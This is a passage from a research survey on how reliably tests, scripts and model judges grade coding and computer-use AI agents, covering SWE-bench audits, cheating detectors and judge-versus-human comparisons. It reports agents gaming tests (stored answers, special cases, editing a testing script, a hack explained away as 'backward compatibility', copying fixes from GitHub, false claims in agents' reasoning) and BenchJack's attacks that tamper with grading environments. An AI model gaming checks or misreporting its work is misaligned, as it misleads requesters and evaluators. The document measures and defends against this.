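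The held-out tests raise an alarm when a program passes every visible test but fails a hidden one. A file check raises one when the agent edits or deletes the test files. The model judge reads the problem and the final code and looks for stored answers or similar tricks. People then reviewed the flagged runs. For GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, the published counts give the following results over 308 runs:

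| Detector | Confirmed cheating caught | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 6 of 11 | 6 |
| Test-file check | 0 of 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 9 of 11 | 3 |

Gabor and colleagues give the number of confirmed cases as 12, but their table of the judges' errors adds up to 11.

The held-out tests missed cheats that passed everything, and programs that memorised some answers but still failed a visible test. Of the six other alarms they raised, three were honest mistakes, such as a correct but slow program, and three were heuristics, partial methods that work on many test cases without solving the problem. Another three of Claude's heuristics passed both the visible and the held-out tests. To a requester, these three are false passes whether or not they count as cheating.

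The file check found nothing in these 308 runs because neither agent touched the test files. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did, editing the testing script once, which the researchers counted as cheating even though its program was correct. The held-out tests did not detect the edit because the program passed them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro also deleted the script at least five times after solving the problem, apparently out of a habit of tidying up.

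The detectors agree only partly. The judge and the held-out tests must have overlapped on at least four of the 11 cases (9 + 6 − 11 = 4), while the file check found a different kind of behaviour. The judge did best, but the comparison favours it. People seldom reviewed runs that no detector had flagged, so the table would omit cheating that all three missed.

Ghosh's comparison avoids that problem because cheating on impossible tasks can be identified without human labels. A Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules about file changes, network use and copied test values caught 27. The judge and the rules each wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. All 55 cheats were plain special cases in short programs, which are easy for a judge to spot.

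Model judges catch less cheating on larger projects. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86–89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, depending on the judge and the version. One agent had to make Django prefer new setting names over outdated ones, but the faulty test required the opposite. The agent wrote code to satisfy the test and described it as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the explanation. These judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, are old, and the results for Sonnet 5.5 on short programs don't show whether newer judges still catch less cheating on large projects.

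### From the experiment to ordinary work

These designs are strongest at showing what causes cheating. When the tasks and the model stay the same and only the instructions change, a large change in cheating must come from the instructions. Researchers can test the effect of training in the same way. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments that rewarded cheating, and its cheating rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench problems rose from 3% to 38%. Fixed conditions also make it fair to compare models within one study.

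None of the experiments gives the rate of cheating or of false passes in ordinary work. Their designers chose how often an agent meets a contradictory test or an untested combination of features, as Phan and colleagues did with the planted shortcuts in CheatBench. EvilGenie shows how much that choice matters. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 in Codex cheated once (0.7%). On the nine problems where the tests reject some correct answers, it cheated four times (44%). If a share u of a user's tasks has faulty tests that the agent can see, these rates imply an overall rate of:

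0.44u + 0.007(1 − u)

That is 3% when u is 5% and 23% when u is 50%. The 44% is uncertain because it comes from four cases out of nine, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 73%. Estimating u requires inspecting the tasks.

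## Inspecting tasks and graders for defects

To find out how many tasks have faulty tests, inspectors read each task's description, tests and reference fix. They judge whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution and reject every bad one. Inspection is therefore the main way to find false fails, which studies of passing work cannot detect.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of an audit of this kind. OpenAI ran its model o3 on the tasks 64 times and selected the 138 (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

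| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check features the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

The pylint task whose tests import a helper function by name has narrow tests, while a SymPy task has wide tests. The SymPy task's description reports that a function misses one root of an equation, but the developers' pull request fixed three separate issues with that function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported issue but failed the tests for the other two.

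OpenAI audited only tasks on which o3 kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. A task whose tests reject correct work is very likely to end up in that group. If the engineers were right about the 82 flawed tasks, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The true share could be higher, because the tests for the 362 unaudited tasks might also reject some correct fixes. They can't reject all of them, since o3 regularly passed.

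This choice of tasks also determined which flaws OpenAI could find. Weak tests help agents pass, so most tasks with weak tests are probably among the 362 that nobody reviewed. The audit shows that tests wrongly reject some work, but not whether scores are too low overall.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had already used the benchmark's hardest tasks to estimate how much of the whole benchmark is invalid. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, the invalid tasks among the 85 make up about 6% of the benchmark. Applying the rate to tasks that only one or two agents solved as well raised the estimate to 10%. This is well below OpenAI's minimum, although Brand and Denain say they judged tasks strictly to get an upper bound. Inspectors evidently differ a good deal on which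 tasks are flawed.

An agent can also pass a flawed task without doing better work. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Strict tests therefore favour models that saw the fix in training.

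### Why METR found so few false fails

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers found only one issue out of 27 where the tests had rejected a patch they would merge. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected an acceptable patch. If a task has flawed tests but the agent's patch is wrong, OpenAI counts the flaw but METR does not count a false fail.

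METR's standard was also stricter. By that standard, rejecting a working patch is not a false fail if a maintainer would send the patch back for its style.

A rough calculation shows how much these differences matter. The models in METR's study failed 42% of tasks on average. If they failed every flawed task (16.4% of the benchmark), flawed tasks made up 39% of their failures. Suppose 60% of the failing patches on those tasks worked, and maintainers would merge 40% of the working ones, the same share they merged of passing patches. False fails would then make up 0.39 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 9%, of all failures. That is two or three issues in 27, with about a one-in-four chance of finding one or none. METR's count is therefore weak evidence against OpenAI's audit.

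### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter examined the descriptions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286.

OpenAI then reviewed those 286 tasks in two ways. AI agents explored each task's code, ran its tests and investigated failed attempts, repeating this several times before a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis. The agent review classified 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken, and the engineers classified 249 (34.1%). In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

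OpenAI sorted the defects into four types. Overly strict tests require details that the description does not give. Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and a developer could not reasonably infer. Misleading descriptions point agents to the wrong behaviour. These three types can cause false fails. The fourth type, low-coverage tests, checks too little and causes false passes.

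The two reviews differed most on low coverage. Engineers judged it the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Both figures are probably too low, because the filter relied partly on failed attempts, which rarely reveal a weak test. In 97 of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, SWE-ABS's stronger tests rejected a patch that had passed the original tests. Some of the stronger tests may have been too strict, but the much higher rate suggests that missing checks are hard to spot by reading.

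The count of broken tasks may also be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared. Models can still pass broken tasks, so subtracting 30% from 100% doesn't give the highest score a model can reach. The best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even if that model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agent review called broken, or 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests, lucky guesses, and fixes the model had memorized or looked up could all explain such passes.

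### Datacurve's random sample

The startup Datacurve audited SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026, when it launched a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks from 91 open-source projects, with hand-written graders that check what the software does instead of how the agent wrote it.

Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, and ten model configurations attempted every task three times. A model judge then decided whether each patch solved the task. VentureBeat reports these results:

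| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepted wrong work | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Grader rejected correct work | 24% | 1.1% |

VentureBeat writes that SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. These percentages must be shares of all reviewed attempts rather than the error rates *a* and *f*, because VentureBeat also reports that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. As shares of all reviewed attempts, they add up to 32.5%, which matches. If they were *a* and *f*, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of them and could not exceed 24%.

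P − C is the share of false passes minus the share of false fails, so SWE-Bench Pro's average pass rate in this sample was 15.5 points too low. The graders also rejected more than 24% of the correct work. If 60% of the attempts were satisfactory, for example, *f* would be 40% and *a* would be 21%.

Unlike OpenAI, Datacurve chose its tasks at random, so its results can represent the whole benchmark. But 30 tasks is a small sample, and a faulty test can misjudge all 30 attempts at its task. If the attempts at each task all got the same kind of verdict, the 24% would be compatible with a true rate from 12% to 42%.

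No human reviewer made the final verdicts, and a judge that too readily accepts plausible but incorrect patches would report too many false fails. The judge's close agreement with DeepSWE's graders suggests it is not simply erratic, though DeepSWE's tasks may be easier to judge. Datacurve produces training data for coding models and has a commercial interest in showing that its benchmark is better. It has published its tasks and the agents' trajectories, so others can check the comparison.

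### Loosening the tests and grading again

Researchers can also loosen the tests and re-grade rejected work to check whether it was good. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified.

Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, first read each task's description and tests. Each model had to imagine competent developers who had never seen the tests and decide whether every correct fix those developers might write would pass. The models rated each task from 1 to 4, where 3 or 4 meant the tests would reject some reasonable fix. A task counted as overspecified only if both models rated it at least 3.

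On 206 tasks already known to be overspecified or sound from earlier human audits or agents' results, this method caught 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4 of the 94 sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. Correcting the 23% for the method's error rates gives 22.5%, so those errors hardly affect the estimate. However, the 206 tasks were clear cases, and the models may do worse on borderline ones. In the three projects whose maintainers worked with METR, the method flagged 22 of 95 tasks, also 23%.

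The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to take longer, but the gap was over 50 percentage points even among tasks that take about as long. The gap could still have another cause, so Aggarwal and Hu looked at the failed patches.

From the flagged tasks, they collected 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the fix but had not broken any other tests. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened any test requirements that it judged the task description left open. The new tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the reference fix and the patches that had passed before. They accepted 1,331 of the failed patches (61%).

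One pylint task is to make the program store its data in a standard location, and the issue specifies the folder. All 30 submissions failed the original test, which requires a different folder. They all passed the loosened test, but it accepts almost any folder named after pylint, including some with no basis in the issue.

Loosening any test lets more patches pass, even if the original test was fair. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen a requirement in 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. When the model was allowed to leave the tests unchanged, it did so for all 79 tasks.

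The control allows a rough correction. Suppose the loosened tests accept every correct patch and 29% of wrong ones. The share of the 2,186 patches that were correct is then:

(0.61 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) = 45%

Counting all 1,331 newly passing patches as successes would raise the submissions' scores by about 9 points on average. With the correction, the increase is about 6.6 points, assuming that wrong patches pass the loosened tests equally often in both groups of tasks. Aggarwal and Hu treat their uncorrected figures as an upper bound.

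### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Maintainers can instead repair the task. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks flagged by two automated audits. If a description left out something the tests required, the engineers could add it. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference fix, then had to solve the task from the new description. If the fault was in the tests, the engineers usually discarded the task. A final review before release changed many more tasks.

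| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement missing from the description | 119 | 22 |
| Weak tests | 1 | 33 |
| Description gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, about twice the share that OpenAI called broken. But 223 of them needed changes only to their grading files, often to stop the grader from running unrelated tests. Missing requirements and contradictions affected 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark. The 66% therefore measures how much maintenance the benchmark needed, and the graders may never have given a wrong verdict on many of those tasks.

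On the 642 remaining tasks, 11 systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4%, with Claude Opus 5 in first place. The developers do not report total scores for the same systems on the original benchmark, so the full effect of the repairs is unknown. In one example they give, the old grader could not run its tests if an agent had edited one of the same test files. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs this way, and none with the new grader.

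Better task descriptions also helped agents pass. In one task, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The test requires the name "Sample" for an application whose name can't be read, but the old description led agents to report "Sample.app". Every system passed once the description stated the rule. For 18 of the 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, every system that attempted the old version had failed.

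Fixing the grader and adding a missing requirement to the task both raise scores, but for different reasons. A fixed grader passes the same patch that it wrongly failed before. Adding a requirement lets agents pass because they now know what the test checks, which doesn't show that their earlier patches were acceptable.

Other changes lowered scores. During an earlier round of repairs, the developers found that a frontier model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%), close to the 74% calculated earlier from Cursor's rerun of Claude Opus 4.8.

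At a score of 99.4%, at most 0.6% of attempts can be false fails. The score does not limit false passes, and Rajan could still build wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 V2 tasks.

### When errors cancel but rankings change

On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-ABS's stronger tests lowered the leading agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points, and Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests raised them by about 9. If the changes added up, the original scores would be only about 6 points too high. They would interact, though, because some patches that pass the loosened tests might fail the stronger ones. Even so, large errors in opposite directions can leave an average score nearly right.

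Grader errors cancel out when false passes and false fails are equally common. They can cancel out in the average over several agents even if they don't for any single agent.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 60 have sound tests, 20 have tests that are too strict and 20 have tests that are too weak. Agent A correctly completes 64% of the tasks in each group, and agent B completes 56%. The weak tests pass 80% of incorrect solutions from either agent. B saw the original fixes in training, so its correct solutions always include the details that the strict tests require, while A's never do.

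| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True completion rate | 64% | 56% |
| Effect of strict tests | −12.8 points | 0 |
| Effect of weak tests | +5.8 points | +7.0 points |
| Pass rate | 57% | 63% |

The average pass rate and the average true completion rate are both 60%. But agent A's pass rate is 6 points lower than the other agent's, even though its true completion rate is 8 points higher. In general, a ranking reverses when the worse agent's net gain from grading errors exceeds the better agent's by more than the difference between their true completion rates.

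The effects are also uneven on real leaderboards. Aggarwal and Hu found that loosening the tests would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission's total and change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions. One submission using GPT-5.2 would gain 60 tasks and climb from joint 23rd to joint 14th. The TRAE agent that fell from first to fifth under SWE-ABS's stronger tests would rise from third to first under the loosened ones. Its position depends on which kind of error researchers correct, so correcting only one kind could make the ranking worse.

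### What an attacker could achieve

Auditors can also check whether an agent could pass without doing the task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to search benchmarks for ways to do this. BenchJack works out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, lists possible flaws, and builds an attack. The attack must go through the benchmark's official evaluation and use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary run.

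BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and OSWorld. On nine of them, its attacks scored close to 100% without solving a single task. The main weaknesses were that the agent could change the grading environment or influence output that the grader trusted.

These scores show how far an attacker could inflate a result, but not how often ordinary agents try. BenchJack found an opportunity to cheat in almost every task, but its agent was told to look for one. By contrast, CAISI's audit of older models on SWE-bench Verified found that gaming the tests succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts, though this is a lower bound.

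Exploitable graders and overly strict tests are also easy to confuse. Wang, Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass, but the audit found tests that reject correct solutions.

There may be ways to cheat that BenchJack doesn't find. A first round of repairs stopped nearly all of the original attacks, but BenchJack then found new ones. The share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of repairs reduced it to below 10%, and on two of them, OSWorld and WebArena (a set of web-browsing tasks), BenchJack no longer found a successful attack.

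Isolating the grader removes many opportunities for an agent to interfere with grading. SWE-Bench Pro V2 and *DeepSWE v1.1*, an updated version of Datacurve's benchmark, both copy only the agent's code changes into a fresh environment for grading, so anything else the agent altered on its machine doesn't affect the result. The submitted changes can still contain harmful code, so V2's developers inspect them separately.

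### Publishing audit results

Other researchers can make little use of an audit unless they know which tasks it found faulty. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its overall findings on SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, a leaderboard would include the results of any audits, the unstated requirements that tests assume, the steps taken to prevent leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot inspect.

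Scores that leave out flagged tasks need careful interpretation, because flawed tasks are often harder. On SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu's method flags 13% of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes but 58% of those that take over an hour. Leaving out the flagged tasks would raise the 30 best submissions' average score from about 74% to 88%, partly because the remaining tasks are easier. If each task's label were published, readers could compare scores on flagged and unflagged tasks that take a person a similar amount of time.

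## Comparing computer-use graders with human labels

Work done by clicking, typing and browsing is harder to grade than code, partly because one request can have many acceptable results. A correct spreadsheet may list its records in any order, and a logo can fit the client's description without matching a reference image. An agent can also reach the right result but do something unwanted on the way. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that put a vehicle part in a shopping cart when it had only been asked to compare two shops' delivery options for the part.

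The evidence is also harder to read. A long task leaves hundreds of screenshots, and the one that shows whether the agent succeeded may be in the middle. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that some results, such as a changed file or a background setting, may never appear on screen. On live websites, products sell out and login pages block agents, so a task that an agent can complete today may be impossible next week.

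A script that inspects the final state can read files and settings directly. But its author has to foresee every acceptable result, and evaluators can't run it on someone else's web server. A model judge works on any website, but it has to infer what happened from screenshots and the agent's own account, which may be false.

### Two early studies of web agents

In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues examined web agents on live sites using their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. The judge from an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager, used the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but the answer might be made up, and the judge could miss the relevant screenshot among the others. Xue and colleagues' judge, WebJudge, first lists the key points of the task and picks out the most relevant screenshots. It then assesses the attempt using the key points,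 those screenshots and the agent's actions, and ignores the final answer. Rosset and colleagues report that WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge.

*AgentRewardBench*, by Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, appeared the same year and compared a range of judges with expert labels on 1,302 trajectories from five web benchmarks. No judge had a precision above 70%, meaning that the experts labelled at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed as failures. The experts agreed with one another 89.3% of the time, so disagreement among them could not account for most of those errors.

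### Scripts that reject good work

Cui and colleagues checked the grading scripts of OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld, on 361 tasks. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 55.9% of them, or about 202. People reviewed every run that the scripts passed and found no false passes. Two annotators then reviewed the runs that failed. One judged 37 of them to be good work, the other judged 35, and they agreed on 34.

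Adding those 34 runs raises the success rate from 55.9% to about 65%. The scripts had rejected 14% of the satisfactory runs, and about 21% of their failing verdicts were wrong, twice the 10.7% that *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found among the failing verdicts it checked. The scripts may have rejected an even larger share of satisfactory runs by a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They passed 22.4% of its runs, but the published figures imply that people accepted between 28% and 31%.

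In most of the rejected work that Cui and colleagues describe, the agent reached an acceptable result in a form the script did not expect. One task asks the agent to identify a photograph of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script allowed only a few names, including "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". In another task, the agent switched Chrome to Korean with typed commands instead of the settings menu, and was graded as failing.

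Other cases are debatable. In one, an agent asked to add a column to a table with columns A and B put it in column D, but the script checked only column C. The instruction did not specify a position, but a requester might object to the empty column. If a few of the 34 are like this, the corrected success rate is slightly too high.

The finding of no false passes applies to agents that were trying to do the tasks. BenchJack's attacks passed OSWorld tasks without doing them, so an agent that looked for such exploits could have produced many false passes. The reviewers also judged whether the task was complete, so they may not have counted damage elsewhere on the machine.

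#### Scripts written by models

The results are worse for scripts that language models write. In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated more than 24,000 computer tasks for training agents, each with its own checking script. One model proposed the task and the script, a second reviewed the logic, and a third tried the task on a real machine to see whether the script responded correctly. Of the scripts, 94.5% ran without breaking, but a script that runs can still check the wrong thing.

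Experts therefore reviewed 160 trajectories, ten from each of 16 applications. The scripts agreed with them on 82.5%, with 11 false passes and 17 false fails. The average conceals a large difference between everyday and scientific software:

| Applications | Runs | Successful according to experts | Agreement | Failed runs that the scripts passed | Successful runs that the scripts failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
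| Everyday, from OSWorld | 100 | 82 | 78% | 9 of 18 | 13 of 82 |
| Scientific, from ScienceBoard | 60 | 35 | 90% | 2 of 25 | 4 of 35 |

On the everyday applications, a script that passed every run would have agreed with the experts 82% of the time, more often than the real scripts did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.31 for these applications, compared with 0.80 for the scientific software. The scripts passed half of the everyday runs that the experts judged to be failures, but there were only 18 such runs, so the true rate could be from 29% to 71%.

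The errors nearly cancel in this sample, so the scripts' pass rate (69%) is close to the experts' (73%). They would not cancel for an agent that fails more often. At the error rates for the everyday applications, an agent that truly completed half its tasks would have a pass rate of about 67% under the scripts.

### A judge built by trial and error

Rosset and colleagues spent three weeks improving a model judge for web tasks, the Universal Verifier, and measured its agreement with human labels after each change. Kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7 over 32 experiments.

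About half of the improvement came from better rubrics. Early rubrics often included criteria that nobody had asked for. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville and find songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric deducted points for missing ticket information and web links, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. The verifier now writes its rubric from the task alone, before it reads the trajectory. When one model call did both, it tended to write criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done.

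The criteria also have to be independent, so that the verifier doesn't deduct points several times for one mistake. In one task, the agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and then look up that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducted points for the wrong name but not for the net worth search, which the agent carried out correctly for Timberlake.

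To handle long trajectories, the verifier rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for each. It scores the work once from the agent's text and again with the screenshots, and differences between the two scores help expose invented claims. In one case, the agent reported that a model improved on a captioning measure by 6.2%, but the page it had opened showed 2.8%. A separate step looks for side effects, because a rubric written in advance can't list them.

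Part of the rise in kappa may not carry over to other data. The researchers tuned and measured the verifier on the same 140 trajectories, which their own annotators had labelled according to the project's guidelines. Kappa also varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with no change to the prompts, so small gains between versions could be noise.

#### Higher agreement, worse success rate

A judge can agree with people more often and still give a less accurate success rate. The annotators counted 58% of the 140 attempts as successes. The published error rates imply these pass rates:

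| Judge | Kappa | Failed attempts passed | Successful attempts failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 63% |
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 37% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 48% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 40% |

The judge with the lowest kappa comes closest to the 58% success rate because it happens to wrongly pass about as many attempts as it wrongly fails. The Universal Verifier almost never passes a failed attempt, but it rejects a third of the successful ones, which puts its estimate of the success rate 18 points too low. That may be a good tradeoff for choosing training examples, since nearly all the attempts it accepts are sound, but its scores would need correcting before being used for a leaderboard.

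A stronger model alone does not solve the problem. Switching WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 made it much stricter, which removed most false passes but nearly doubled the rate of false fails.

### Outcome and process

Rosset and colleagues collected two human labels for each attempt. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process label records how well the agent worked, given obstacles outside its control. It comes from a score:

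process score = points earned / points available

The score includes only criteria that turn out to apply. For example, if the task is to find the price of a window seat on a particular flight and the flight does not exist, the score excludes the price criterion. An attempt counts as a process success if it scores at least 0.8.

The process and outcome labels differ when the website stops the agent from finishing the task. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page it has no password for can earn full marks for process, even though the user doesn't get the product. On WebTailBench, another set of web tasks, the Universal Verifier counted 63.5% of GPT-5's attempts as process successes but only 39.9% as outcome successes. The benchmark's own grader passed 62.5%. If the verifier's outcome verdicts are right, that figure overstates how often users got what they wanted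 by 22.6 percentage points.

The outcome matters most to a requester. The process label is useful for comparing agents' skill because it does not penalise an agent for a sold-out product, but it is more subjective. Before seeing any model's verdict, pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.57 on outcomes and 0.45 on process, so one judge's kappa on outcome labels is not comparable with another's on process labels.

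### Errors in the human labels

The annotators in that comparison worked for Browserbase, an outside company, and labelled 106 trajectories from Online-Mind2Web in two stages. They first judged each trajectory without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict, then read its reasoning and could change their labels. Going by the published figures, the share they counted as successful appears to have fallen from about 28% to about 16% after the second stage.

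One annotator explained some of the changes. In one task, the user had asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters, so the annotator at first accepted its choice, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another task, the agent had found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. These look like real failures that a person skimming an otherwise competent trajectory would miss.

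The second stage also favours the verifier in the published results. Rosset and colleagues report a kappa of 0.58 between the Universal Verifier and the annotators, about the same as between two annotators, but the annotators had read the verifier's verdict before giving those labels. On the first-stage labels, the verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators, although raw agreement was similar, at 79% and 80%. The annotators never saw the reasoning of WebJudge or WebVoyager's judge, so it could not have changed the labels in those judges' favour.

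Expert labels can also be wrong. Rosset and colleagues randomly sampled 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful and that had ended within the step limit. An expert reviewed them and rejected eight. In one rejected attempt, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot.

The paper's "false positive rate" of 0.27 is therefore the share of labelled successes that were wrong, with a 95% interval from 14% to 44%. It gives a rough estimate of the share of failed attempts that the annotators accepted. AgentRewardBench has 312 labelled successes and 283 labelled failures among the attempts that ended within the limit. If 27% of the success labels were wrong and all the failure labels were right, the annotators would have accepted about 23% of the failed attempts.

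These label errors distort the comparison of judges. A lenient judge gets credit for making the same mistake as the annotators, and a careful judge that rejects the attempt appears to be wrong. However, the eight rejections are one expert's opinion, and nobody checked the labelled failures in the same way.

### Comparing scripts and judges on the same runs

Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, graded agents with both scripts and a model judge. Their benchmark, MiniWeb, has 369 tasks on 65 artificial websites. Because they run the sites themselves, the scripts can read a log of every request the agent's browser sends. The judge grades the same attempts from a rubric, the log and the screenshots.

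The first test of both graders used 183 successful human demonstrations. It also included, for each demonstration, a version cut off before the last required step and an attempt in which nothing happened. The scripts were right on 98.9% of these cases and the judge on 98.2%.

Real agents were harder to grade. On 3,689 attempts by ten agents, the judge and the scripts agreed 93.1% of the time. People then reviewed 120 attempts chosen to cover each combination of verdicts. When the sample was reweighted to represent the full set, the judge matched the human labels on 92.2% of attempts and the scripts on 88.9%.

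These numbers also show how often both graders were wrong. When they disagree about whether an attempt succeeded, exactly one of them is right. Let r be the share of all attempts on which both are right, and x the share on which they disagree and the judge is right. Then:

r + x = 92.2% and r + (6.9% − x) = 88.9%

Solving these gives r = 87.1% and x = 5.1%, so the judge was right in about three-quarters of the disagreements. But the graders agreed on 93.1% of attempts and were both right on only 87.1%, so both were wrong on about 6%. If people had reviewed only the disagreements, they would have missed nearly half of the attempts where at least one grader was wrong. These shares are approximate because they come from 120 labelled attempts.

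On desktop tasks, a judge that can inspect the machine may also agree with human labels more often than scripts do. Cui and colleagues built one that starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, then opens earlier screenshots if needed. If the answer is still unclear, it runs commands or operates the computer itself. On the 361 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it agreed with the human labels 92.9% of the time, compared with about 90.6% for the benchmark's own scripts. The judge passed about 67% of the runs, close to the 65% that people accepted.

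The scripts, however, made only false fails, while the judge made about 15 false passes and 11 false fails. A judge that used the same model but saw only the task and the final screenshot agreed with people on just 73.8% of the runs, so access to evidence mattered a good deal.

Cui and colleagues also found that an agent's text can mislead a judge. With the weaker agent, a judge given only screenshots was right on 86.7% of runs. Adding the agent's text and actions lowered its accuracy to 85.3%, a drop the researchers attribute to false statements in the agent's reasoning.

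### Long recordings with one thing wrong

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) tested judges on much longer tasks. The benchmark has 523 successful and 850 unsuccessful examples, with a median of 121 steps. Professional annotators, rather than AI agents, produced all of them by writing pairs of similar instructions and recording themselves carrying out both. Each recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other.

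In one failure, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the finished design. A judge who hasn't seen the instruction cannot tell that anything is wrong. When the researchers withheld the instructions, one model called 98.9% of the recordings successful, whether or not they matched the instructions.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures. On the 528 hardest examples, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, at 80.9%. It wrongly failed 28% of the successes and wrongly passed 10% of the failures. When GPT-5.5 received the whole recording at once instead, it scored 68.6%. But the tools lowered the score of the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 77.6% to 70.4%.

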